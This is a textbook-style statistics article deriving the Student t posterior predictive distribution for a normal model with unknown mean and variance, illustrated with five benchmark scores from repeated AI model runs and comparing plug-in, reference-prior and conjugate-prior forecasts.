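# Posterior predictive distributions for a normal model with unknown mean and variance

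## The normal model, the plug-in forecast and the predictive distribution

In Bayesian statistics, a posterior predictive distribution is the probability distribution of a future observation, given a model and the data observed so far. It describes the next measurement, whereas most of elementary statistics estimates fixed quantities such as a population mean. For a normal model with unknown mean and variance, it is exactly a Student t distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal but has heavier tails.

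Suppose a laboratory runs an AI model five times on the same benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, and records 62, 65, 61, 67 and 65 percent correct. The scores differ because language models usually pick their words partly at random. The obvious single guess for a sixth run is the average, 64, but the actual score will probably differ from it by more than a percentage point. A more useful forecast assigns probabilities to the whole range of possible scores.

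### The normal model

A normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ has the density

p(y | μ, σ) = 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−(y − μ)² / (2σ²)).

The mean μ sets the centre of the curve, and the standard deviation σ, the square root of the variance, sets its width. About 68 percent of observations fall within one σ of μ, and 95 percent within 1.96σ. The usual reason for choosing this curve, given in *BDA lecture 3* (course slides for the textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis*), is that many small sources of variation, added together, tend to produce something close to it. A benchmark score is a sum over many questions, so this reason applies fairly well. Scores move in steps and cannot pass 0 or 100, whereas the normal curve is smooth and unbounded. At 64 percent, with a scatter of two or three points, those limits are too far away to matter.

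The model also assumes that the runs are independent given μ and σ. Someone who knew both parameters exactly would learn nothing about the sixth run from the first five. The five scores help only because μ and σ are unknown and the scores provide information about them. All six runs must share the same μ and σ, so a change to the AI model or the scoring after the fifth run would make the forecast invalid.

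The scores sum to 320, so the sample mean is 64. The deviations from it are −2, 1, −3, 3 and 1, and their squares sum to 24. Dividing by n − 1 = 4 gives the sample variance s² = 6, so s is about 2.45. Dividing by 4 instead of 5 corrects for the sample mean lying closer to the data than the true mean does.

### The plug-in forecast

The simplest way to forecast is to substitute 64 for μ and 2.45 for σ, then calculate probabilities from the resulting normal distribution. The central 95 percent interval is 64 ± 1.96 × 2.45, or about 59.2 to 68.8. Duke University's *Notes 13. Prediction* describes this plug-in approach as reasonable and as the main method of prediction in classical statistics, but criticizes it for replacing all uncertainty about the parameters with a single estimate.

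The interval is right only if μ is exactly 64 and σ is exactly 2.45, but another five runs of the same model would give different estimates. The mean of five runs has a standard deviation of σ/√5, here a little over one point. The sample standard deviation s also varies between sets of five normal observations, with a standard deviation of about a third of σ. An error in the centre lowers coverage in either direction, because the interval loses more observations at one end than it gains at the other. According to Duke's notes, even when σ is known and only the mean is estimated, a nominal 95 percent plug-in interval based on five observations contains the next one about 93 percent of the time.

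### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A Bayesian analysis replaces the two point estimates with a probability distribution over all pairs of μ and σ. It starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each pair was before the five runs. The prior might be based on earlier tests of similar models, or it might be so wide that it hardly favours any value over another.

The likelihood is the density that the normal model gives to the five recorded scores, regarded as a function of μ and σ. Because the runs are independent given the parameters, the five densities multiply, and apart from a constant the product is

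L(μ, σ) = σ⁻⁵ · exp(−[24 + 5(64 − μ)²] / (2σ²)).

The 24 is the sum of squares around the sample mean, and the other term in the bracket grows as μ moves away from 64. For any sample the bracket is (n − 1)s² + n(ȳ − μ)², where ȳ is the sample mean and s² is the sample variance; *BDA lecture 3* works through the algebra. The likelihood depends on the data only through n, ȳ and s², so another five scores with the same mean and variance would give the same forecast.

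With five runs, the likelihood falls by a factor of 5.3 when μ moves from 64 to 66 and σ stays at 2.45, but by a factor of only 3.3 when σ rises from 2.45 to 4 and μ stays at 64. A standard deviation of 4 is therefore plausible. If it were the true value, the central 95 percent of runs would stretch from about 56 to 72, well beyond the plug-in interval at both ends.

Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the product so that the total probability is one:

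p(μ, σ | y) = p(y | μ, σ) p(μ, σ) / p(y).

Here y stands for all five scores. The left-hand side is the posterior distribution, which describes what is known about the parameters after seeing the data. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) point out in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that the posterior is sensitive to the choice of prior when the sample is small, as it is here with only five runs.

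### Averaging over the posterior

The posterior predictive distribution of a new score ỹ is the average of all the normal curves that μ and σ could produce, each weighted by the posterior probability of its parameters:

p(ỹ | y) = ∫∫ p(ỹ | μ, σ) p(μ, σ | y) dμ dσ.

Simulation can approximate the predictive distribution without any calculus. Each round draws a mean and a standard deviation from the posterior, then draws one score from the normal curve with those parameters. The first pair might be 63.1 and 2.0, and the second 65.2 and 4.1. After many thousands of rounds, the histogram of the scores approximates the predictive distribution, and the range that holds its middle 95 percent is a prediction interval. The parameter draws are no longer needed at that point. *BDA lecture 3* shows the difference from the plug-in forecast in two pictures, the first with one fitted normal curve over the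 data and the second with many curves, each from its own posterior draw.

Both draws are necessary. *Posterior Predictive Sampling*, a chapter in the manual for Stan, a widely used programming language for Bayesian models, calls the draw of the new observation critical, because even a forecaster who knew the parameters would be uncertain about the outcome. A histogram of the means from the first draw alone shows the distribution of μ, which is far too narrow to forecast a score.

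Averaging over the posterior can change a forecast considerably when the sample is small. *Posterior Predictive Inference*, an online text, gives an example with counts, where the arithmetic is easy to check. Three of ten newborns are boys, and the next twenty births are forecast using a prior that treats every proportion of boys as equally likely. The plug-in forecast fixes the proportion at 0.3 and gives a 1.7 percent probability that boys will outnumber girls among the twenty. Averaging over the posterior gives 13 percent. The two forecasts have similar centres, and most of the gap between these probabilities comes from proportions well above 0.3, which ten births cannot rule out. If the observed sample were 160 births with the same 30 percent share of boys, the two probabilities would differ by only a percentage point or two.

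For the normal model, *On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis* (2010) plots a predictive density computed from ten observations against the true normal density, which has mean 10 and standard deviation 1. The predictive density is wider, which the paper describes as typical. But if the ten observations happen to lie close together, the predictive density can be narrower than the true one, because it is based on those observations alone.

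### Scatter and ignorance

The forecast involves two kinds of uncertainty. WPI's *Predicting a Future Observation* begins with the case where μ is known. The forecaster predicts μ, and the new observation differs from it by an amount with standard deviation σ. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more runs can't reduce it. The other kind, epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about the parameters, and it shrinks as runs accumulate.

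Haußmann and colleagues write the variance of a prediction as the average variance that would remain if the parameters were known, plus the variance that comes from not knowing the mean. If σ² is known to be 6 and there is no prior information about μ, the sum is 6 + 6/n, which is 7.2 after five runs, 6.3 after twenty and 6.06 after a hundred. Lancaster University's *Bayesian statistics* notes that the uncertainty about a new observation never falls below σ², however certain the mean becomes. In the benchmark example σ is also unknown, which widens the forecast further.

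Haußmann and colleagues note that the line between the two kinds depends on the model. In their example, the fall of a die is random only for someone who does not track its exact motion. Similarly, a computer generates the randomness in benchmark runs, so a person who knew the starting value and every detail of the calculation could in principle work out the sixth score in advance. The scatter is irreducible for someone who sees only the five scores.

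How much uncertainty more data would remove also depends on where the data come from. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) shows that a rigorous split into reducible and irreducible parts has to specify how the further data will be gathered. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) separates ignorance that more of the same data would remove from ignorance that only a different source of data would remove. Suppose the benchmark's answer key contains errors that lower every score by two points. A thousand further runs would pin down μ very precisely but would not reveal the errors. The errors would not harm a forecast of the sixth run, which uses the same key, but an estimate of how many questions the model really answers correctly would be two points too low.

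Old data can even make a forecast worse. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) considers a source that changes at an unknown time. Using every past observation is then most likely a mistake, but the right amount of history to keep depends on when the change happened, which the forecaster is trying to find out. A laboratory faces this problem when its supplier updates the model between runs without announcing it.

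### An interval for the mean and an interval for the next run

A reader who looks for "the 95 percent interval" of the five runs may well find 61.0 to 67.0, which is a confidence interval for μ. It is calculated as 64 ± 2.776 × 2.45/√5, where 2.776 replaces 1.96 because σ is estimated. The 95 percent means that if the laboratory repeated the five runs many times and computed an interval from each set, 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true mean. The interval is not a forecast that the sixth score will fall between 61 and 67.

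One formula covers both problems. NIST's *Prediction Limits*, a page of software documentation from the US standards institute, gives the interval for the mean of m new observations as

ȳ ± t · s · √(1/n + 1/m),

where t is the multiplier from the Student t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, 2.776 for five runs. When m is very large, the term 1/m vanishes, the mean of the new observations is practically μ, and the formula gives back the confidence interval. For a single new run m is 1, and the interval is about 56.6 to 71.4, more than twice as wide. Since 1/m is never zero, the interval for a new observation is always wider than the one for the mean, as ASTM, another standards body, also stresses.

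*Introducing prediction intervals for sample means* (Contini, Spence and Stanley, 2024) gives a laboratory example in which 100 adults have a mean blood concentration of 80 parts per million of some substance, with a variance of 225. The confidence interval for the population mean is about 77 to 83. The 95 percent prediction interval for the mean of a second study with 200 people is only slightly wider, at 76.35 to 83.65. With m = 1, the same formula gives an interval of about 50 to 110 for one further person. The confidence interval is therefore unsuitable for judging whether an individual patient is normal, because most healthy people would fall outside it.

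With five benchmark runs the mistake is easy to overlook, because all five scores lie between 61 and 67. It is obvious in a larger sample. A hundred runs with the same mean and variance would give a confidence interval of 63.5 to 64.5, but single runs would still scatter between roughly 59 and 69. Error bars that show the standard error, s/√n, can cause the same confusion. They measure how precisely the mean is estimated, but *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* warns that readers may take them for the spread of the data. For the five runs, the bar extends from 62.9 to 65.1 and excludes three of the five scores.

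Training does not reliably protect against this. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, by Zhang, Heck and colleagues, reports three preregistered randomized experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and tenure-track faculty. Participants saw the same findings drawn with the uncertainty of the estimate, the variability of individual outcomes, or both. Those who saw only the uncertainty of the estimate could substantially overestimate the effect of a treatment, and showing both made judgements more accurate.

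## How uncertainty about the mean and the standard deviation combine

The interval of 56.6 to 71.4 for the sixth run differs from the plug-in interval in two ways. A factor of √(1 + 1/n) allows for the error in the estimated mean, and a multiplier of 2.776 instead of 1.96 allows for the error in the estimated standard deviation. Both come from averaging normal curves over the posterior distribution, first over μ with σ held fixed and then over σ.

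### Averaging over the mean

Suppose the forecaster knows σ and uses a flat prior for μ, which favours no value over any other. As a function of μ, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−n(μ − ȳ)² / (2σ²)). This is a normal curve, so the posterior distribution of μ is normal with mean ȳ and variance σ²/n.

The next score is μ plus the scatter of a single run, which has variance σ² and is independent of the forecaster's error about μ. Gundersen, in *Bayesian Inference for the Gaussian*, marks the line of the derivation where the independence of the runs comes in. The sum of two independent normal quantities is also normal, and its mean and variance are the sums of the separate means and variances, as Bishop shows in *The Gaussian Distribution*. The predictive distribution for a given σ is therefore

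ỹ | σ, y ~ Normal(ȳ, σ²(1 + 1/n)).

For five runs and σ² = 6, this again gives a variance of 7.2, and a standard deviation of 2.683. The central 95 percent interval is 64 ± 5.26, or 58.7 to 69.3. This extends the plug-in interval of 59.2 to 68.8 by less than half a point at each end, so most of the widening must come from uncertainty about σ.

### The posterior distribution of σ²

With σ unknown, the forecaster needs a prior for both parameters. The reference prior, meant for cases where no prior information is to be put in, is

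p(μ, σ²) ∝ 1/σ².

This prior is flat in μ and gives equal weight to every doubling of σ, so the range from 1 to 2 points gets the same weight as 2 to 4 or 4 to 8. *Inference and Decision-Making with Multiple Parameters*, a chapter of an online textbook, treats it as a limiting case of the conjugate priors in the next section.

The total weight of this prior is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution. The posterior is a probability distribution as long as there are at least two different scores. After a single score of 62, the posterior density of μ would be proportional to 1/|μ − 62|, which has infinite area under its curve. *Epistemic Modeling Uncertainty of Rapid Neural Network Ensembles for Adaptive Learning* (2023), an engineering paper that uses the same predictive distribution, explains intuitively that one observation is enough to estimate a mean but not a variance.

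Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the joint posterior,

p(μ, σ² | y) ∝ (σ²)^(−n/2 − 1) · exp(−[(n − 1)s² + n(ȳ − μ)²] / (2σ²)).

The next step integrates over μ, which appears only in the second term of the bracket. The integral of exp(−n(ȳ − μ)² / (2σ²)) is √(2πσ²/n), so it contributes one factor of σ and leaves

p(σ² | y) ∝ (σ²)^(−(n − 1)/2 − 1) · exp(−(n − 1)s² / (2σ²)).

This is a scaled inverse-chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and scale s². Equivalently, (n − 1)s²/σ² has a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of n − 1 squared independent draws from a standard normal. The factor of σ from the integral reduces the degrees of freedom from n to n − 1. If μ were known, there would be n degrees of freedom.

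For the five runs, 24/σ² is a sum of four squared standard normal draws, so a computer can simulate σ² by drawing four such numbers, adding their squares and dividing 24 by the total. The average total, 4, gives σ² = 6. A total of 8 gives 3, and a total of 1.5 gives 16.

The resulting distribution is very lopsided. Its density peaks at σ² = 4, its median is about 7.2 and its mean is 12. The central 95 percent of the probability lies between 2.2 and 49.5, which corresponds to values of σ from about 1.5 to 7 points. The probability that σ is larger than 4 is 17 percent. Minka (1998), in *Inferring a Gaussian distribution*, plots the joint posterior for another sample of five and advises readers to remember the picture "whenever someone claims to have 'fit a Gaussian' to their data".

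### Averaging over σ²

The predictive density is the average of the normal curves from the first stage, weighted by the posterior distribution of σ²:

p(ỹ | y) = ∫ p(ỹ | σ², y) p(σ² | y) dσ².

Write v for σ² and d for ỹ − ȳ. Apart from constants, the normal curve contributes

v^(−1/2) · exp(−d² / (2(1 + 1/n)v)),

and the posterior contributes

v^(−(n − 1)/2 − 1) · exp(−(n − 1)s² / (2v)).

In the product the powers of v add up to −n/2 − 1 and the two exponentials merge into one, so that

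p(ỹ | y) ∝ ∫₀^∞ v^(−n/2 − 1) · exp(−A / (2v)) dv, with A = (n − 1)s² + d²/(1 + 1/n).

Now substitute w = A/(2v). Then v = A/(2w) and dv = −A/(2w²) dw, and the integral becomes

(A/2)^(−n/2) · ∫₀^∞ w^(n/2 − 1) e^(−w) dw.

The remaining integral is the gamma function Γ(n/2), a constant that does not involve the new score. The predictive density is therefore proportional to A^(−n/2). Dividing A by the constant (n − 1)s² gives the usual form,

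p(ỹ | y) ∝ [1 + (ỹ − ȳ)² / ((n − 1) s² (1 + 1/n))]^(−n/2).

This is a Student t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, centre ȳ and scale s√(1 + 1/n). The scale is the factor that stretches the standard t curve, and it is smaller than the standard deviation of the forecast. For the five runs, the bracket is 1 + (ỹ − 64)²/28.8, the power is −5/2 and the scale is 2.683. The standard t curve with four degrees of freedom has 95 percent of its area between −2.776 and 2.776, so the 95 percent interval is 64 ± 2.776 × 2.683, or 64 ± 7.45.

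The same result appears in Murphy (2007), *Conjugate Bayesian analysis of the Gaussian distribution*, lecture notes that many later derivations follow. Anyone copying formulas from the notes should check the definition of s², because the opening sections divide the sum of squares by n, which for the five runs would give 4.8 instead of 6. Using that value in the formula above would shorten the interval by more than a tenth.

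The quantity A is the sum of squared deviations of all the scores, including the new one, from their new mean. Minka uses this fact to derive the predictive distribution by another route. If the sixth score were 70, the mean of the six would be 65 and the squared deviations would be 9, 0, 16, 4, 0 and 25, a total of 54. The formula gives 24 + 36/1.2, which is also 54. The density at 70 is then (24/54)^(5/2), or 13 percent, of the density at 64, compared with 5 percent on the plug-in curve.

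It is also possible to avoid the integral altogether. *Bayesian estimation of the low-energy constants up to fourth order* (2022), a nuclear physics paper, needs a t distribution for the next coefficient in a series and obtains it from a rearranged form of Bayes' rule. In the notation used here the rule is

p(ỹ | y) = p(ỹ | σ², y) p(σ² | y) / p(σ² | ỹ, y).

The denominator is the posterior the forecaster would have after also seeing the new score. It belongs to the same family as the posterior in the numerator, so both have known formulas. All terms in σ² cancel, and what remains is again proportional to A^(−n/2).

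*Bayesian predictive densities as an interpretation of a class of Skew-Student t* (2018) credits the predictive density under this prior to a 1975 paper by Aitchison. The statistician Harold Jeffreys had already derived a more general formula. It gives the predictive density for the mean and spread of a whole second sample, according to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), a commentary on his main book. The formula reduces to the t distribution above when the second sample has one observation.

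### A check with two observations, and a rival prior

Suppose we have only two scores, 62 and 65. Three runs of the same model are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so each is equally likely to have the middle score. A third score should therefore fall between the first two with probability 1/3. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* notes that Jeffreys proved this property of the predictive distribution by full integration, although it follows from exchangeability alone.

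The t formula passes this check. For n = 2, it has one degree of freedom, a centre of 63.5 and a scale of 2.598, so the probability of a value between 62 and 65 is exactly 1/3. Under the plug-in curve, it is 52 percent.

The check also helps to choose between priors. Jeffreys had a general rule for constructing priors that do not depend on how the parameters are expressed. For μ and σ jointly, the rule gives 1/σ², whereas the reference prior, written in terms of σ instead of σ², is 1/σ. The extra power of σ in the denominator gives more weight to small standard deviations. Minka uses the 1/σ² prior, so his predictive distribution has n degrees of freedom instead of n − 1. For the five runs, the 95 percent interval would be 57.8 to 70.2, more than a point shorter at each end. For the scores 62 and 65, the 1/σ² prior gives a probability of 1/2 that the third score falls between them, but by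 symmetry it should be 1/3.

Jeffreys made an exception to his general rule here, for a different reason. Suppose a laboratory runs fifty models twice each and assumes that they share one σ but have fifty different means. The general rule then gives an estimate of σ² that is about half the true value because, unlike the reference prior, it does not deduct a degree of freedom for each mean. With a single mean, the difference between the two priors is modest and vanishes as n grows, but it still matters with five runs.

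### Why the curve has a sharp peak and heavy tails

An average of normal curves with the same centre but different widths is not normal. In the simplest case, σ² is 2 or 22 with equal probability. The mixture then has variance 12, the average of the two, but a different shape from a normal curve with variance 12.

At the centre, the narrow curve has a density of 0.282 and the wide one 0.085. The mixture's density is their average, 0.184, compared with 0.115 for the single curve. The height of a normal curve at its centre is proportional to 1/σ, so the narrow curve rises above the single curve by more than the wide one falls below it. Five points from the centre, the narrow curve is almost zero and the wide one is still low, so the mixture has a density of 0.024, compared with 0.041 for the single curve. Twelve points from the centre, almost all the mixture's density comes from the wide curve.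 The mixture has a density of 0.0016 there and the single curve 0.0003, so an outcome that far away is more than five times as likely under the mixture.

The t distribution is a mixture of normal curves with infinitely many widths. Compared with a normal curve of equal variance, the forecast density for the sixth run is higher within about 2.6 points of 64, lower from there to about 10 points away, and higher beyond that. This order also holds beyond this example. *Oscillations in Mixture Models* cites a theorem by Shaked that compares a mixture with a single component of the same mean. The mixture's density minus the component's changes sign exactly twice, from plus to minus and back to plus. Applied to the squared distance from the centre, whose mean is the variance, the theorem gives two crossings on each side of the peak.

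"Sharp" here means sharper than a normal curve of the same variance. The plug-in curve has a much smaller variance than the t distribution and a higher density at 64 (0.163 versus 0.140).

*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) describes the same combination of high peaks and heavy tails for quantities whose variance switches between two values. In its most extreme example, the variance is a thousand times its average in one case out of a thousand and zero otherwise. The overall variance does not change, but the kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that equals 3 for every normal curve, rises to 3,000. The posterior for σ² after five runs is far less extreme, but it gives some probability to variances that produce very wide curves.

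### The two widening factors

The t interval for the five runs is 1.55 times as wide as the plug-in interval. This ratio is the product of √(1 + 1/5) = 1.095, which accounts for uncertainty about the mean, and 2.776/1.960 = 1.417, which accounts for uncertainty about the standard deviation. The corresponding factors for 95 percent intervals at other sample sizes are as follows.

| Runs (n) | t multiplier | Factor for the mean | Factor for the standard deviation | Product |
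|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.303 | 1.155 | 2.195 | 2.535 |
| 5 | 2.776 | 1.095 | 1.417 | 1.552 |
| 10 | 2.262 | 1.049 | 1.154 | 1.211 |
| 30 | 2.045 | 1.017 | 1.044 | 1.061 |
| 100 | 1.984 | 1.005 | 1.012 | 1.017 |

With three runs, uncertainty about the standard deviation more than doubles the width of the plug-in interval, and uncertainty about the mean adds another 15 percent. Together they widen the interval by only 6 percent with thirty runs, so the plug-in interval would be adequate for many purposes.

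The relative sizes of the two factors depend on the level of the interval as well as on n. For large n, the factor for the mean exceeds 1 by about 1/(2n), and the factor for the standard deviation exceeds 1 by about (1 + z²)/(4n), where z is the normal multiplier. At the 95 percent level, z is 1.96, so the excess for the standard deviation is about 2.4 times the excess for the mean for any large n. The two are equal at the 68 percent level, where z = 1, and uncertainty about the mean matters more for narrower intervals. The level matters because an error in σ stretches or shrinks the whole curve, which has its largest effect far from the centre.

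With five runs, uncertainty about the standard deviation widens the 50 percent interval by a factor of 1.098, slightly more than the 1.095 from uncertainty about the mean. At the 99 percent level, the factor for the standard deviation rises to 1.79, while the factor for the mean stays the same. A forecaster who corrects only for uncertainty about the mean therefore fixes a good part of the error in the middle of the distribution but very little in the tails.

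### The variance of the forecast

The earlier split of the forecast variance into scatter and uncertainty about the mean, known as the law of total variance, also holds when σ is unknown. The expected value of σ² then takes the place of the known one:

Var(ỹ | y) = E(σ² | y) + Var(μ | y).

The first term is (n − 1)s²/(n − 3), which for the five runs is 24/2 = 12. Given σ, the posterior of μ has variance σ²/5 and a mean of 64 that doesn't depend on σ, so the second term is 12/5 = 2.4. The total variance is 14.4, compared with 6 for the plug-in forecast, so the standard deviation of the forecast is about 3.8 points instead of 2.45.

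The posterior mean of σ² is twice the sample variance here, even though s² is an unbiased estimate of σ². Unbiasedness describes the average of s² over repeated samples with σ² fixed, whereas the posterior holds the sample fixed and lets σ² vary. Under the reference prior, the posterior mean of 1/σ² is exactly 1/s², which makes the posterior mean of σ² larger than s². For example, if σ² were 4 or 12 with equal probability, 1/σ² would average 1/6, but σ² would average 8 rather than 6. The actual posterior has a long upper tail, which raises the average to 12.

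The total variance exceeds the plug-in variance by 8.4. Uncertainty about σ alone adds 6, and uncertainty about the mean would add 1.2 if σ² were known to be 6. The other 1.2 arises only when both parameters are unknown, because the large values of σ that raise the expected value of σ² also imply a larger error in the mean.

These formulas require more than three runs, because with two or three the expected value of σ² is infinite. Every prediction interval is still finite. A later section covers the consequences for extreme outcomes and expected values.

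### When the forecast is wider

Whether the predictive distribution is wider than the plug-in forecast, as textbooks often state, depends on which normal curve is used as the plug-in forecast and on what "wider" means.

Under the reference prior, the central t interval is longer at every level than the central interval of the normal curve with variance s². This is because s²/σ² has posterior mean 1, and as it rises, the probability that a new run lands outside a fixed interval around the centre falls at a decreasing rate. Averaging over the uncertainty about σ therefore gives a higher probability than setting σ equal to s.

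For example, s²/σ² might be 0.5 or 1.5, so σ² would be 12 or 4. In the first case, about 17 percent of runs centred on 64 would fall outside the interval from 59.2 to 68.8, and in the second about 1.6 percent. The average is 9 percent, compared with 5 percent if σ² equalled s². Uncertainty about the mean raises the average further. An informative prior that favours small values of σ can instead bring it below 5 percent.

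A forecaster might instead plug in the posterior mean of σ², which is 12. The t distribution still has a larger variance (14.4) than the resulting normal distribution, but its sharper peak makes its central 50 percent interval narrower. The interval extends 1.99 percentage points on each side of 64, compared with 2.34 for the normal. The table gives the distance from 64 to each end of the central interval, in percentage points, for the t distribution and three normal curves.

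| Level | Normal, variance 6 | Student t | Normal, variance 12 | Normal, variance 14.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.65 | 1.99 | 2.34 | 2.56 |
| 80% | 3.14 | 4.11 | 4.44 | 4.86 |
| 90% | 4.03 | 5.72 | 5.70 | 6.24 |
| 95% | 4.80 | 7.45 | 6.79 | 7.44 |
| 99% | 6.31 | 12.35 | 8.92 | 9.77 |

The Bayesian forecast's t interval is narrower than the interval from the normal forecast with variance 12 at the 50 and 80 percent levels, but wider at the 95 percent level. The two intervals have the same width just below the 90 percent level.

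The last column uses a normal curve with the same variance as the predictive distribution, which Minka mentions as a possible substitute for the exact result. With five runs, its 95 percent interval differs from the exact one by only about a hundredth of a point. But the curve is too wide in the middle, and its 99 percent interval is more than two and a half points too short on each side.

As in the earlier example with ten observations, the forecast can still be narrower than the true distribution when the observations happen to lie close together. With n = 5, the 95 percent interval is shorter than the true central 95 percent range whenever s is less than about 0.64σ, which happens in about 20 percent of samples. The forecaster cannot tell from the five scores alone whether this has happened.

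## Conjugate priors and what they do to the interval

The reference prior leaves out everything the laboratory knew before the five runs. The laboratory may have tested an earlier version of the model, or it may know from other models how much scores on this benchmark usually vary. A conjugate prior can include such knowledge and still give a Student t forecast. Depending on the conjugate prior, the interval may be narrower or much wider than the reference prior's.

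*A Compendium of Conjugate Priors* traces conjugate priors to a 1961 book by Raiffa and Schlaifer. A conjugate family exists whenever the likelihood depends on the data only through a fixed number of summaries, however large the sample. The normal model meets this condition because its likelihood depends only on n, ȳ and s².

### The normal-inverse-gamma prior

The conjugate prior for the normal model has one part for the variance and one for the mean. The variance σ² has an inverse-gamma distribution, which means that 1/σ² has a gamma distribution, with shape α₀ and rate β₀. Given σ², the mean is normal:

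μ | σ² ~ Normal(μ₀, σ²/κ₀).

The joint density is

p(μ, σ²) ∝ (σ²)^(−α₀ − 3/2) · exp(−[2β₀ + κ₀(μ − μ₀)²] / (2σ²)).

The prior has the same form as the likelihood, whose bracket is (n − 1)s² + n(μ − ȳ)², so it works like earlier data. κ₀ is a number of imaginary runs with mean μ₀, and 2β₀ is an imaginary sum of squares with 2α₀ degrees of freedom. The estimate of σ² from these imaginary data would be β₀/α₀.

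A prior with μ₀ = 60, κ₀ = 1, α₀ = 2 and β₀ = 8 contains as much information about the mean as one run with a score of 60. It contains as much information about the scatter as a sum of squares of 16 with four degrees of freedom, which is a variance of 4. No single set of runs could produce this prior, because one run gives no information about scatter. But a laboratory that started from the reference prior would arrive at exactly this one after running the present model once, with a score of 60, and another model five times, with a sample variance of 4, assuming that the two models share σ but not μ.

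The same prior appears in textbooks under other names, and O'Reilly's *Conjugate joint prior for the normal distribution* warns that notation varies between authors. Murphy lists how to convert between the forms. The normal-gamma form describes the precision 1/σ² instead of σ² and keeps the same four numbers. The normal-inverse-chi-squared form replaces α₀ and β₀ with the degrees of freedom ν₀ = 2α₀ and the variance estimate σ₀² = β₀/α₀, both equal to 4 in the example. All of these forms give the same forecast.

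### The update rules

When Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the powers of σ² add up and so do the brackets. The two terms that contain μ combine by completing the square:

κ₀(μ − μ₀)² + n(μ − ȳ)² = (κ₀ + n)(μ − μₙ)² + κ₀n(ȳ − μ₀)² / (κ₀ + n).

The posterior is therefore another normal-inverse-gamma distribution, with parameters

μₙ = (κ₀μ₀ + nȳ) / (κ₀ + n)

κₙ = κ₀ + n

αₙ = α₀ + n/2

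βₙ = β₀ + (n − 1)s²/2 + κ₀n(ȳ − μ₀)² / (2(κ₀ + n)).

The new centre μₙ is an average of the prior mean and the sample mean, weighted by the numbers of imaginary and real runs. κₙ is the total number of imaginary and real runs. Each real run adds 1/2 to αₙ, which adds one degree of freedom.

βₙ is half of a total sum of squares with three parts. The prior and the scatter of the scores supply two of them, and the third measures the disagreement between the prior mean and the sample mean. In the example, an imaginary score of 60 joins 62, 65, 61, 67 and 65. The mean of the six values is 63.33 and their sum of squares is 37.33. The five real scores account for 24 of this, and the remaining 13.33 is the disagreement term, 5 × 4²/6.

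The integral over μ and σ² runs as it did under the reference prior, with these numbers in place of the old ones. The next score has a Student t distribution with 2αₙ degrees of freedom, centre μₙ and squared scale

βₙ(κₙ + 1) / (αₙκₙ).

The ratio βₙ/αₙ is an estimate of σ², and (κₙ + 1)/κₙ replaces the earlier factor 1 + 1/n. The same formula, with the prior's parameters instead of the updated ones, gives the forecast before any data are observed.

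The reference prior corresponds to κ₀ = 0, β₀ = 0 and α₀ = −1/2. The normal prior for μ contributes a factor of 1/σ however small κ₀ becomes, and α₀ must be negative to offset it. The online chapter *Bayesian Analysis of the Normal Distribution* takes the limit with α₀ = 0 instead, so it gets the same predictive distribution as Minka, with n degrees of freedom.

### Three priors for the five runs

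The table compares the reference prior with three informative priors. All intervals are at the 95 percent level.

| Prior | μ₀, κ₀, α₀, β₀ | Interval before the runs | βₙ | Degrees of freedom | Interval after the runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | any, 0, −1/2, 0 | none | 12 | 4 | 64 ± 7.45 |
| (a) | 60, 1, 2, 8 | 60 ± 7.85 | 26.7 | 9 | 63.3 ± 5.9 |
| (b) | 50, 1, 2, 8 | 50 ± 7.85 | 101.7 | 9 | 61.7 ± 11.6 |
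| (c) | 64, 1, 10, 10 | 64 ± 2.95 | 22 | 25 | 64 ± 2.95 |

For prior (a), the new centre is (60 + 320)/6 = 63.3, and βₙ is 8 + 12 + 6.7 = 26.7. The squared scale is 26.7 × 7/(4.5 × 6) = 6.91, so the scale is 2.63. With nine degrees of freedom the multiplier is 2.262, so the interval is 63.3 ± 5.9.

This interval is a fifth shorter than the one from the reference prior. The scales are almost the same, 2.63 and 2.68, so nearly all of the reduction comes from the multiplier, which falls from 2.776 to 2.262. Five scores alone cannot rule out a σ of 6 or 7 points. The imaginary data make such values much less plausible, which thins the tails of the forecast.

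Prior (b) differs from (a) only in its mean, which is 50 instead of 60, but its interval is almost twice as long. The disagreement term is 5 × 14²/12 = 81.7, or 80 percent of βₙ. The estimate βₙ/αₙ of the variance rises to 22.6, although the five scores have a sample variance of 6 and the prior's estimate is 4. Under this prior, μ should lie within a couple of σ of 50, so a sample mean of 64 is evidence for a large σ. With the other parameters unchanged, a prior mean more than about 7.2 points from 64 makes the interval longer than the reference prior does.

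When σ is known, a conflict of this kind does not change the width of the interval. The posterior variance of μ would be σ²/6 whether the prior mean was 60 or 50. *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement* (2016) criticizes conjugate priors in general because they average the conflict away, so the posterior variance can give a false sense of certainty. When σ is unknown, a wrong prior mean does widen the interval, because the normal-inverse-gamma prior counts the error as scatter between runs. The forecast would then be too wide if the laboratory had just guessed badly.

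Prior (c) has the right mean but encodes a strong belief that the runs scatter little. Its imaginary sum of squares is 20 with 20 degrees of freedom, a variance of 1. Adding the 24 from the real scores gives 44 with 25 degrees of freedom, so the estimate of σ² is only 1.76. The interval, 61.05 to 66.95, excludes two of the five scores, 61 and 67. Its width is almost exactly the same as before the runs, because the higher estimate of σ² offsets the gain in knowledge about the mean.

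The data can conflict with the prior on the mean or the prior on the variance, so *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) checks the two separately. Under prior (b), the probability of a sample mean at least 14 points from 50, given the observed scatter, is about 1 in 2,000. Under prior (c), the probability of a sample variance of 6 or more is about 1 in 400. Under prior (a), the corresponding probabilities are 14 percent for the mean and 35 percent for the variance, so the five runs give no reason to doubt that prior.

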